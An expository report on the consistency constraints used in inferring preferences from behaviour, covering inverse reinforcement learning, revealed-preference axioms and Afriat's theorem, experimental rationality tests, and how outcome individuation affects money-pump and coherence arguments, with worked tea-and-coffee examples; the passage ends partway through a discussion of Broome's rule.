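# Consistency constraints on inferring preferences from behaviour

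## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

Inferring a preference from behaviour means reasoning from what someone did to what they wanted. People do this with one another all the time, and several disciplines have developed methods for it. Economists estimate what consumers value from what they buy. Philosophers ask what would justify attributing beliefs and desires to a stranger based on the stranger's behaviour. Machine learning researchers write programs that observe an expert performing a task and estimate what the expert is trying to achieve.

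Researchers usually infer preferences from behaviour to draw conclusions about situations that nobody has observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the economic and machine-learning methods and gives an example of each. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data alone cannot show what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated Danish households' preferences for cars under the existing tax, then computed what the same households would do under other taxes. Google Maps used 110 million recorded trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used the estimates to recommend routes. Both projects go beyond the data by assuming that the preferences that explain the observed choices also govern the unobserved ones.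 Without some assumption of this kind, an observer can learn very little about preferences from behaviour.

### Histories and interpretations

A *history* is a record of what an agent observed, which options it had and what it did, in order. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on what numerical rewards can express, uses a simpler notion, a finite sequence of observations paired with actions. The options should also be recorded, because taking tea when there is nothing else to drink is no evidence of liking it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, including those that never come up. A history is therefore only a sample of what a policy would produce.

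An *interpretation* assigns beliefs and preferences, and sometimes a decision procedure, to an agent based on its behaviour. It *fits* a history if an agent with those attributes would have behaved as the agent did in that history. Often several interpretations fit all the behaviour equally well, which philosophers call *underdetermination*. A *coherence constraint* is a rule about how the interpretations of different histories must relate to each other. For example, it might require that a person be assigned the same tastes on Tuesday as on Monday. Such a rule can exclude a set of interpretations even if each one fits its own history perfectly.

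### Utility and belief

Interpretations are usually described in the vocabulary of decision theory, where a *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them. Suppose someone's utilities are 10 for fresh coffee, 6 for tea and 0 for stale coffee. Doubling each number and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 5. The ranking is unchanged, and the gap between fresh coffee and tea is still two-thirds of the gap between tea and stale coffee (4 against 6 before, 8 against 12 after). Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, explains that the standard theory fixes utilities only up to changes of this sort, so the zero point has no meaning, and neither does one outcome's having "twice" the utility of another. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a utility number has meaning only through the preferences it represents, and that two functions with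 quite different numbers can mean the same thing.

When an agent does not know what an action will lead to, the theory ranks actions by *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If our drinker thinks the coffee in the tin is as likely to be stale as fresh, coffee has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Tea has an expected utility of 6, so she should take tea, even though she likes fresh coffee better.

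Her probabilities can change as she learns things. The standard rule for updating them is *conditionalisation*, which replaces each probability with the probability given the new evidence. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 0.2 chance that the coffee is stale, which gives coffee an expected utility of 8, well above tea's. Then she notices that the lid is off. She thinks the lid would be off with probability 0.9 if the coffee were stale and 0.15 if it were fresh. Before she looked, the probability that the coffee was stale and the lid off was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that it was fresh and the lid off was 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The probability that the coffee is stale is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12) = 0.6, so coffee's expected utility drops to 4 and she takes the tea.

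### One cup of tea

An observer sees only that someone with both tea and coffee to hand takes tea. She may prefer tea, with a utility of 10 for tea and 6 for coffee. She may prefer coffee but believe this coffee is stale, as in the calculation above. Or she may prefer coffee, believe it is fresh, and have reached for the wrong tin.

Any choice could be explained as a slip, so the explanation needs a model of how likely slips are. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a rule on which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power α times its expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows she makes fewer mistakes. With α at 0.5 and utilities of 10 for coffee and 6 for tea, she chooses tea about 12 per cent of the time. Fit is then a matter of degree. A preference for coffee fits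 a choice of tea poorly, but an interpreter who thinks that slips are common and stale coffee is rare could reasonably conclude that the choice was a slip.

Evans and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a less trivial setting, a simulation of an agent that walks through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. In one episode the agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of the short route past a doughnut shop. It may be avoiding temptation or choosing erratically. If there is also a noodle shop that is closed, the agent may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The human subjects who judged such episodes also recognised that a few actions can have quite different explanations.

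### Environments, rewards and planners

Unlike choosing a cup of tea, walking to the café involves a series of steps, each of which changes what the agent can do next. Researchers describe such cases by specifying an *environment*, which consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each action in each state, and the interpreter assumes the agent is pursuing a large total over time. Later rewards usually count for less. For example, if each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, someone who gets −1 for walking to the café and 10 for fresh coffee one step later has a total of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is more than the 6 she would have got from the tea in front of her. So an observer who sees her leave the kitchen without drinking the tea should not conclude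 that she wasn't thirsty.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) estimates a reward function from observed behaviour in a known environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the IRL problem for optimal behaviour, and later methods allow for mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) allows for any departure from optimality by introducing a *planner*, the decision procedure, including any biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π when p(R) = π. This is the strictest form of fit, because it assumes that the observer knows the whole policy rather than part of it. The equation still has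 many solutions, especially when the planner is unknown.

The inferred preferences also depend on what the modeller includes in the environment. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out that payoffs can be inferred from choices only under assumptions about the available options, the agent's information, how actions change the situation and the source of apparent randomness. If the model omits something that matters to the agent, its effect can end up in the estimated reward. Suppose a model of the kitchen has no variable for whether the coffee is stale. If our drinker keeps taking tea because she finds the lid off the coffee, the model can only represent this as a taste for tea. It will fit her behaviour in that kitchen quite well but wrongly predict that she would take tea in a café.

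### How one history can bear on another

More evidence helps, but only if the interpreter has some view about how it relates to the existing evidence. One history of behaviour can inform the interpretation of another because it continues the other, because the two branch from a common past, or because they resemble each other across times, agents or environments. This report introduces this three-part division to organise the explanation, rather than taking it from the literature.

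*Continuation* is the simplest case. The next morning the drinker opens a sealed tin of coffee, with the tea beside it, and takes coffee. If she likes tea better and never slips, she should have taken tea again. Her choice of coffee rules out that interpretation only if her tastes stayed fixed, since she could have liked tea yesterday and coffee today. The interpreter excludes that change by requiring that tastes stay fixed while beliefs change by conditionalisation, which is a coherence constraint. Even then, if slips are possible, a tea-lover who slipped today fits the two mornings exactly as well as a coffee-lover who slipped yesterday (0.88 × 0.12, or about one in ten, in both cases). The coffee-lover who was worried about staleness fits them much better than either, because she would have made both choices without error.

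*Branching* histories share a past and then diverge, and usually only one of them happens. If the lid had been on, by the probabilities given earlier, the chance of staleness would have fallen to about 3 per cent and coffee would have had an expected utility of about 9.7. Explaining the tea by the missing lid therefore implies that she would have taken coffee had the lid been on, while explaining it by a taste for tea implies that she would not have. A constraint on branches forces the interpreter to accept these implications by requiring the same tastes and starting beliefs on both branches. Since nobody can rerun yesterday morning, the interpreter has to test the claim on another occasion that is similar enough.

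That brings in *resemblance*, which does the most work in practice and is the hardest to pin down. Another morning in the same kitchen is presumably similar enough. What about a friend's kitchen, or a different person in the same kitchen? When Google Maps estimates how people choose routes from the trips of a great many travellers, it treats trips by different people through different streets as evidence about one another. There may be excellent reasons for this, but the data do not announce which differences matter. (The relations can also overlap: Tuesday's breakfast continues Monday's history and resembles Monday's breakfast.)

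### A state of mind or a summary of choices

There is a long-running disagreement about what an interpreter has found once the constraints leave only one interpretation. On the *mentalist* reading, a preference is a state of mind, so someone who prefers coffee likes it more, wants it more or judges it better all things considered. On the *behavioural* reading, which is common in economics, a preference is a convenient description of what someone chooses or would choose.

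The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives several reasons to distinguish preference from choice. Preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions. People also have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as winning one lottery prize or another. Where an agent has no states of mind (the entry's examples are machines, plants and institutions), one can speak only of preferences reconstructed from choice.

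Mentalists also object that if "she prefers tea" just means that she picks tea when coffee is available, it can hardly explain why she picks it. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, accepts that explaining people's choices is a worthwhile aim but still defends the behavioural reading. She imagines a flatmate who sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. He can easily explain this by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to keep her nerves down. But if he used a formal model whose only outcomes were "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", he would have to conclude that her preference changed, that she acted against it, or that she was indifferent. Indifference is the wrong answer if she would have put up with some inconvenience to get her chosen drink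 on either day. So he must describe the outcomes in more detail, including the meeting, the caffeine, how much coffee is left and anything else that could sway her.

The repaired model uses preferences between these very detailed outcomes, and Thoma doubts that people generally have attitudes to them. Someone making coffee half asleep is thinking about coffee, and has formed no view about having coffee on a day without a meeting when there is enough left for her flatmate. A simpler attitude, her liking for the taste, explains her choice. An interpreter can infer that liking from a pattern of choices whether or not the detailed preferences are real mental states. The behavioural reading also covers rats and pigeons, and it applies to habit and impulse as readily as to deliberation.

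A mentalist might reply that choices could not stay consistent across so many considerations unless the agent were somehow weighing them. Thoma answers that learning or evolution could produce consistent habits without conscious weighing, since inconsistent choosers risk sure losses. She concedes that the description of the options has to match what the agent believes about them, or every change of belief will look like an inconsistency. The missing lid is an example of this problem. A history therefore has to record what the agent observed as well as what it did.

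Still, the behavioural reading seems incomplete. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette without identifying what this person values. That failure matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the person, though hardly at all to someone forecasting tobacco sales. A behaviourist can say that the wish to quit is another of those simpler attitudes, to be inferred separately, but daily smoking is weak evidence of it.

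Coherence constraints serve different purposes on the two readings. For a mentalist, there is a fact about what the agent wants, and a constraint is only as good as the assumption about minds behind it. Thoma's handbook chapter lists three conditions for recovering beliefs and desires from choices by way of decision theory: the choices must mostly reflect the agent's preferences, the preferences must mostly obey the theory's axioms, and the resulting probabilities and utilities must correspond to her actual beliefs and desires. The third condition does not follow from the first two, because an agent who can be described as maximising expected utility can perhaps be described in some other way as well. An interpretation could therefore satisfy every constraint and still be false. For a behaviourist, interpretations that agree about every choice, actual and hypothetical, are not rivals, and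 the reason to adopt a constraint is that it yields a simpler summary or better predictions. She can still take the difference between the slip and the stale coffee seriously, because the next time the lid is off, one of these drinkers will probably have coffee and the other will have tea.

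## Conditions that link one choice to another

The simplest coherence constraint requires a single utility function to explain everything a person chooses. Economists study it as *revealed preference*, mostly for shoppers, because they can work out from prices what else a shopper could have bought. Each observation consists of the day's prices and the *bundle* she bought, meaning the quantity of each good. The theory gives the conditions under which one utility function can explain many such observations.

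Even one purchase rules out some preferences. If a shopper could have bought another bundle for the same money, she presumably likes the one she chose at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, she presumably likes hers strictly more, because she could have bought the cheaper one and spent the change on a bit more of something. That second step assumes there is always something she wants more of. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in their survey of the field, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, that the theory is untestable without some such assumption. Someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything, so a constant utility function fits every possible record of purchases.

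Suppose our drinker buys coffee and tea by weight. On Monday a unit of coffee costs 1 and a unit of tea costs 2, and she buys 2 units of coffee and 4 of tea, for a total of 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. We write the prices as (1, 2) and the bundle as (2, 4). On Tuesday the prices are (2, 1) and she buys (4, 2), again for 10. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 on Monday, and Monday's bundle would have cost only 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 on Tuesday. So on each day she passed up the other day's bundle although it was cheaper. Monday's purchase reveals that she prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2), and Tuesday's reveals the opposite. If we assume she prefers more to less, no utility function fits both purchases, though many fit either one alone.

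### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

On trip t she faces prices pₜ and buys the bundle xₜ. The bundle xₛ from trip s would have cost pₜ·xₛ at those prices. The bundle xₜ is *revealed preferred* to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and *strictly* revealed preferred if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ.

The *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP), in the version that Dziewulski and colleagues use, forbids any pair of purchases in which the first bundle is revealed preferred to the second and the second is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The *generalised axiom* (GARP) extends the ban to chains of any length. If x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃ and so on up to xₖ, then xₖ must not be strictly revealed preferred to x₁. The Monday and Tuesday purchases violate both axioms.

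The *strong axiom* (SARP) also forbids loops in which no step is strict, as long as the bundles differ. Suppose both goods cost 1 and our drinker buys (1, 3) one day and (3, 1) the next, so each bundle costs 4. GARP permits these choices because she may be indifferent between the bundles, but SARP does not. The strong axiom therefore suits an interpreter who assumes that each budget has exactly one best bundle.

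Paul Samuelson proposed the weak axiom and thought it was enough to recover a utility function, according to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003). Hendrik Houthakker later supplied the missing conditions with the strong axiom. Sydney Afriat used a simpler condition that he called cyclical consistency, and Hal Varian gave this condition its present name, the generalised axiom.

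To see what Samuelson's axiom misses, add cocoa to the shopping list. When coffee, tea and cocoa cost 2, 1 and 3, our drinker buys one unit of coffee. When they cost 3, 2 and 1, she buys one unit of tea. When they cost 1, 3 and 2, she buys one unit of cocoa. She has passed up cheaper tea for coffee, cheaper cocoa for tea, and cheaper coffee for cocoa. No two of these purchases contradict each other, because in every pair one of the bundles was too expensive on the day she bought the other. Yet the three together go round in a circle, and no utility function can do that. (With only two goods this cannot happen, and the weak and generalised axioms are equivalent.)

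Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) showed that an interpreter who requires only consistency between pairs can infer a "local" utility function for each pairwise choice, but these functions need not combine into one. Such an interpretation could explain why our drinker took coffee over tea, but would help little with a choice among all three.

The problem would go away if the observer could see that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the weak axiom for choices from menus: if someone takes X when Y is available, she must never take Y and reject X when both are available. If the observer knows her choices from every menu of up to three items, this version is as strong as the strong axiom. If our drinker's choices between pairs form a cycle, whatever she takes from the full menu will conflict with one of them. But shop prices don't produce all these menus,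 so in practice the observer has to check the longer chains.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function on which more is better will satisfy GARP, since a loop containing a strict step would require a bundle to have more utility than itself. The surprising part is the converse, which Afriat proved in 1967. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some utility function explains all of them. He also showed how to find one. A list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every trip, such that

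uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of trips s and t.

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle she bought on trip t. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more the bundle from trip s would have cost on trip t than the one she bought, and is negative if it would have cost less. The multiplier λₜ converts money into utility, and is roughly what one more unit of spending would have been worth to her on that trip. Under the inequality, a more expensive bundle that she passed up can be better than hers by at most what the extra money was worth to her, and a cheaper one must be worse.

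At each day's prices, Monday's and Tuesday's, the other day's bundle costs 2 less than the one chosen, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both multipliers are positive.

With the bundles swapped, she buys (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday. She spends 8 each day, and the other day's bundle would have cost 10. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂, and setting both utilities to 0 and both multipliers to 1 satisfies them. Afriat's recipe defines the utility of any bundle x as the smallest of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). For a units of coffee and b units of tea, that is the smaller of a + 2b − 8 and 2a + b − 8. This function explains both purchases, because each bundle she bought has a utility of 0 and nothing else she could have afforded that day has more. Any bundle she could have afforded on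 Monday has a + 2b of at most 8, so its utility is at most 0, and the same holds for Tuesday with 2a + b.

Fostel and colleagues warn against reading this function as a description of her tastes. Setting u₁ to 1 and u₂ to 0 also satisfies the inequalities, and so does the reverse, so she may prefer (4, 2), prefer (2, 4), or be indifferent between them. More generally, Fostel and colleagues show that if on every trip all the other bundles would have cost more than the one she bought, then every possible ranking of the bundles fits the data.

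Other data that pass the test are more informative. Suppose she buys (2, 4) on Monday for 10, as in the original example, but (1, 8) on Tuesday, also for 10. Monday's bundle would have cost 8 on Tuesday, while Tuesday's would have cost 17 on Monday. The data satisfy GARP, and every acceptable utility function must rank (1, 8) above (2, 4), so the observer learns that she would give up one unit of coffee for four of tea. How far the constraint narrows the preferences she could have depends on how often she turned down something she could afford.

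The utility function that Afriat's recipe produces is always continuous, increasing and *concave*, meaning that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. So any finite record that fits a utility function for someone who always wants more also fits one with these three properties. Economists often assume concavity, and no finite record of purchases at fixed prices could show that this assumption is false.

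A parallel result applies to bets, where the interpreter is trying to infer beliefs. Buehler (1976), in *Coherent Preferences*, calls a set of preferences incoherent if reversing some of them would leave the agent better off whatever happened. He shows, for a range of cases, that coherent preferences could have come from some probability measure. Like Afriat's result, this establishes only that an interpretation exists.

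### Measuring how badly the data fail

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and real purchase data often fail it. Dziewulski and colleagues describe the most common measure of how serious the failure is, *Afriat's efficiency index*, also known as the critical cost-efficiency index. It relaxes the definition of revealed preference. For a number e between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost at most e times what the consumer spent on xₜ, so that pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ. The strict version changes in the same way. The index is the least upper bound of the values of e at which the data pass the relaxed test.

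Our drinker spent 10 each day and could have bought the other bundle for 8. If e is above 0.8, 8 is less than 10e on both days and the contradiction remains. At 0.8, 8 equals 10e, so each bundle is revealed preferred to the other but neither strictly. GARP allows this, so the index is 0.8.

The index can be read as a measure of waste. Whatever her utility function, she must like one of the two bundles at least as much as the other. If that is (4, 2), then on Monday she paid 10 when she could have bought something at least as good for 8. If it is (2, 4), she made the same mistake on Tuesday. Either way, she wasted 20 per cent of a day's budget. Another possible explanation for the failure is limited discrimination, which means she doesn't notice small improvements.

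A single large contradiction can make the index low even if all the other choices are consistent, while many small ones may leave it close to 1. Other measures count how many purchases one would have to discard for the rest to pass (one of the two, in this case), or calculate how much money a trader could make from the shopper. If these prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each bundle on the day it cost 8 and sell it to the shopper on the day she pays 10, for a profit of 4 per cycle.

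### When passing means little

Passing a consistency test is informative only if it was possible to fail. Suppose prices stay the same from one year to the next while a shopper's income doubles. She could still afford last year's bundle, but last year she could not have afforded any bundle that uses up her new income. The two purchases therefore cannot contradict each other, whatever she buys. Contradictions are possible only when the budgets cross, so that each contains some bundles that the other does not. If incomes grow steadily and relative prices hardly change, a household that chose its groceries at random could still pass the test for years.

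Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, addressed this worry by calculating how often an imaginary shopper would fail the test if she picked at random from the bundles that use up each budget. That probability is the test's *power* against random behaviour.

With the original Monday and Tuesday budgets, a random shopper passes the test eight times out of nine. On Monday, at prices (1, 2), a budget of 10 buys anything from 10 units of coffee with no tea to 5 units of tea with no coffee. A Monday bundle would also have been affordable on Tuesday only if it contains no more than 3⅓ units of coffee, which is a third of the range. Likewise, a third of Tuesday's bundles would have been affordable on Monday. The shopper contradicts herself only if both her choices land in those thirds, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The test is weak even though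 these budgets cross. Adding budgets makes it much stronger, since 25 budgets make 300 pairs.

Few people shop at random, so choosing more consistently than a random shopper is weak evidence of maximising anything.

### A test on Dutch households

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran one of the best-known tests on a large and varied group of people, 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions about dividing points between a blue account and a red one. In each decision, a line on a graph showed the available divisions, and its slope set the exchange rate between the accounts. The computer drew the lines at random, so many of them crossed. At the end it picked one decision and, with equal probability, one of the two accounts, and paid the participant a euro for every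 four points in that account.

The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Choi and colleagues report in their appendix that 22.8 per cent of participants had no contradictions and that 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested. They also simulated 25,000 random choosers on budgets drawn in the same way. All of these violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated ones. Most participants were therefore clearly more consistent than random choosers, although most still contradicted themselves at least once.

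Participants aged 16 to 34 had an average score of 0.920, and those aged 65 and over averaged 0.843. People with more education and higher incomes also tended to score higher. The result that attracted most attention was that a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after the researchers allowed for income, education, attitudes to risk and several other factors. They took this as a sign that the experiment had measured a general ability to make decisions.

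That conclusion is less certain than the raw scores. The main estimate is a correlation based on 517 households. When the researchers replaced Afriat's index with Varian's refinement of it, the association was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. In addition, 624 of the participants had taken part in an earlier experiment on risk that estimated how often each person chose at random, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.178. The experiments' different methods may partly explain the low correlation, but one would expect a stronger link if both measured the same general ability.

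In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) object to the usual burden of proof in such tests. A shopper ordinarily counts as a utility maximiser unless her purchases show otherwise, so she can pass just because her budgets gave her little chance to fail. Their test starts from the hypothesis that she chooses at random, and accepts that she is approximately maximising utility only if the data are hard to reconcile with random behaviour. A high efficiency index counts as evidence of this only if it is higher than random choices on the same budgets would be likely to produce.

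Choices that make no sense can also get a perfect score. Someone who puts every point in the blue account maximises the utility function "points in blue" and gets an index of 1. But blue and red are equally likely to pay, so whenever blue is more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by putting everything in red. About 2.5 per cent of participants put almost all their points in one account almost every time.

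In the 2013 working-paper version of the study, Choi and colleagues caught such cases by adding the mirror image of every decision a participant made, with the accounts and their prices exchanged, and testing the 50 observations together. They could do this because each account has an even chance of paying, so 40 points in blue and 20 in red is the same gamble as 20 in blue and 40 in red. With the mirror images included, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

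The drinker's two shopping trips have this form, since Tuesday is the mirror image of Monday. If coffee and tea were two accounts with equal chances of paying, Monday's choice alone would give her an index of 0.8. The participants' average fell not because their choices had changed, but because the researchers treated certain pairs of outcomes as the same, which left one utility function with much more to explain.

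### What the axioms presuppose

A violation of GARP shows that no single utility function of the assumed kind fits the whole record. It is evidence about somebody's preferences only if the record belongs to one agent. Suppose two people share a kitchen and take turns to shop. One always wants twice as much tea as coffee, and the other always wants twice as much coffee as tea. With 10 to spend, the tea-lover buys 2 units of coffee and 4 of tea at Monday's prices, and the coffee-lover buys 4 units of coffee and 2 of tea at Tuesday's. Each shopper is consistent, but the household's combined record violates GARP. A combined record can also satisfy GARP when the shoppers share no tastes. If these two purchases were swapped between the days, they would satisfy GARP even if two strangers had made them.

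Tastes must also stay the same throughout the period the record covers. Choi and colleagues express this by letting utility depend on both the bundle and an unobserved factor, such as a reference point against which people judge their gains. The choices will still satisfy GARP if this factor stays fixed, but may violate it if the factor changes, even though each choice was the best one at the time. The axioms make no allowance for slow and predictable changes, because the result does not depend on the order of the shopping trips.

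The observer must also identify the available options correctly. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer who values two goods equally, can buy them only in whole units, and twice buys one unit of whichever good is more expensive. This violates GARP, yet she is no worse off by her own standards if she could not afford a second unit and had no use for the change. If she could have spent small amounts on something else, even something the observer never recorded, a utility maximiser in her position would have bought the cheaper good and kept the difference.

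Finally, the options have to count as the same each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. These choices violate the weak axiom if staying for tea counts as the same option on both visits. Almost everyone would say that the offer of cocaine changed what staying for tea involved, and an interpreter who treats it as a different option on the second visit finds no violation.

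## When two outcomes count as the same

If tea with a friend counts as a different option once cocaine is also on offer, the visitor's choices are no longer inconsistent. But no two occasions are exactly alike, so an interpreter could remove any inconsistency this way. *Outcome individuation* is the rule for when two outcomes count as the same. Applying a consistency condition requires such a rule, because the condition compares what someone chose on one occasion with what she chose when the same outcomes were available on another.

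### Three cities and three taxi rides

A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are the cities, she prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) credits a version of this example to Steve Omohundro and explains what seems wrong with such preferences. The traveller ends up where she started with $150 less, so she would have done better to stay put. Yudkowsky calls this a *dominated strategy*, meaning some other strategy does strictly better. Philosophers call the general pattern a *money pump*, and it is the basis of what is probably the best-known argument that circular preferences are irrational.

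Now suppose that on a weekday she works in San Jose, has dinner with friends in Berkeley, and sleeps at home in San Francisco. If an outcome is a city at a time of day, she prefers San Jose to San Francisco in the morning, Berkeley to San Jose in the evening, and San Francisco to Berkeley at night. These preferences are among six different outcomes and contain no cycle. A utility function can represent them by assigning 1 to each outcome she chose and 0 to each she turned down. The $150 is what the day cost her. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the same point with the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger, though the passenger is not worried.

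The finer description makes her consistent but her choices less informative. None of the six ways to rank three cities without ties fits her choices on the trip. Of the 720 ways to rank the six timed outcomes, 90 fit, since each choice rules out half of the remaining rankings. The three choices share no outcomes, so none of them bears on the others.

"Berkeley on a weekday evening" can still recur. If she stays in San Jose next Wednesday evening, when a taxi is available at the usual price, the interpreter must explain the contradiction. But "Berkeley on the evening of Tuesday 3 March 2026" can happen only once, so no later choice can contradict a preference for it.

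Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, distinguishes particular prospects from types of prospect. A particular prospect, such as drinking the glass of wine now on the table, can come about at most once, whereas a type of prospect, such as drinking some wine, can come about many times. Classical decision theory, he notes, deals with preferences between particular prospects. He also doubts that a disposition to prefer one type of thing to another has to meet the same rational standards as an actual preference. This is awkward for anyone who infers preferences from behaviour, because nobody faces the same particular prospects twice. The interpreter has to work with types and decide which occasions belong to the same type.

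### Dating every choice

The philosopher Adrian Piper uses the timing of choices to argue that no behaviour can violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers F to G and G to H also prefers F to H. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, she describes a chooser called Cyril who takes F over G, later G over H, and later still H over F. If these choices express a single ranking, they form a cycle. But an interpreter who wants to avoid calling Cyril inconsistent can infer from the third choice that he has changed his mind and now ranks H above G and G above F, a transitive ranking. An interpreter can make the same inference about every cycle, so Piper concludes that the requirement is vacuous.

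Piper's interpreter takes Cyril's tastes to change and attaches dates to his preferences, while the traveller's interpreter kept the tastes fixed and attached times to the outcomes. Either way, the agent's choices can't violate the constraint, because no two of them bear on the same ranking of the same things. The generalised axiom would also be impossible to violate if Tuesday's coffee were a different good from Monday's.

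The psychologist Ward Edwards considered this argument in 1954 and dismissed it as a quibble. Piper reports him as saying that no experiment on choice can mean anything unless experimenters assume that tastes stay constant during it. She replies that this does not follow as obviously as he thought. She seems to be right that Edwards's point settles nothing about Cyril, since researchers' need for an assumption is no evidence that it holds for him. Even if the traveller's tastes never change, the interpreter still has to decide whether Berkeley at dinner time is the same outcome as Berkeley at midnight.

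Piper thinks that common sense supplies what the formal theory leaves out. In her example, a chooser called Horace takes F over G, then G over H, then F over H. If we treat the first two choices as separate events, G is at the bottom in one and at the top in the next. Yet nobody would conclude that Horace had changed his mind about G. Piper explains that we assume he remembers the first choice when he makes the second, and that F remains his favourite throughout. An interpreter might support these assumptions about his thinking by keeping the intervals between choices short or by asking him, but the record of his choices doesn't include them.

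### A utility function for any behaviour

The finest way to distinguish outcomes is to treat each complete history as a separate outcome. Any behaviour then fits some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent acts as observed and 0 to all others. Acting as observed guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible.

The construction still works when chance plays a part. Suppose the traveller's train is late half the time, and she takes a taxi if it is late and waits for it if it is on time. The histories "late, taxi" and "on time, waits" get a utility of 1, and "late, waits" and "on time, taxi" get 0. Her policy has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Always taking a taxi and always waiting would each have an expected utility of 0.5.

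Some versions award a point at every step instead of scoring the whole history. In such a version, an agent might act as observed for two steps and then quit, for a total of 2 points. If carrying on would lose it the second point but earn 10 more over the next ten steps, it would do better by departing from the observed behaviour. These versions must therefore award nothing after the first departure.

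AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. A constant utility function also fits any behaviour, as it did for the shopper, but an interpreter can exclude it by assuming that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. That assumption does not exclude the 0–1 function, which assigns 1 to the observed behaviour and 0 to any departure from it.

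However, the 0–1 function is useless as an interpretation. If it covers only the actions the observer has seen, every possible continuation of the traveller's day has a utility of 1, and the observer learns nothing about what she will do next. If it covers her whole policy, the observer must already know the policy to write the function down. The economists who estimated Danish households' preferences for cars could have fitted such a function to every past purchase without being able to predict the effect of a lower tax. To make predictions, an interpreter has to count some different complete histories as the same outcome.

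### Broome's rule

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on how finely to distinguish outcomes. In his best-known example, Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home counts as one outcome, but not if staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering count as different outcomes. Maurice then ranks staying at home instead of going to Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

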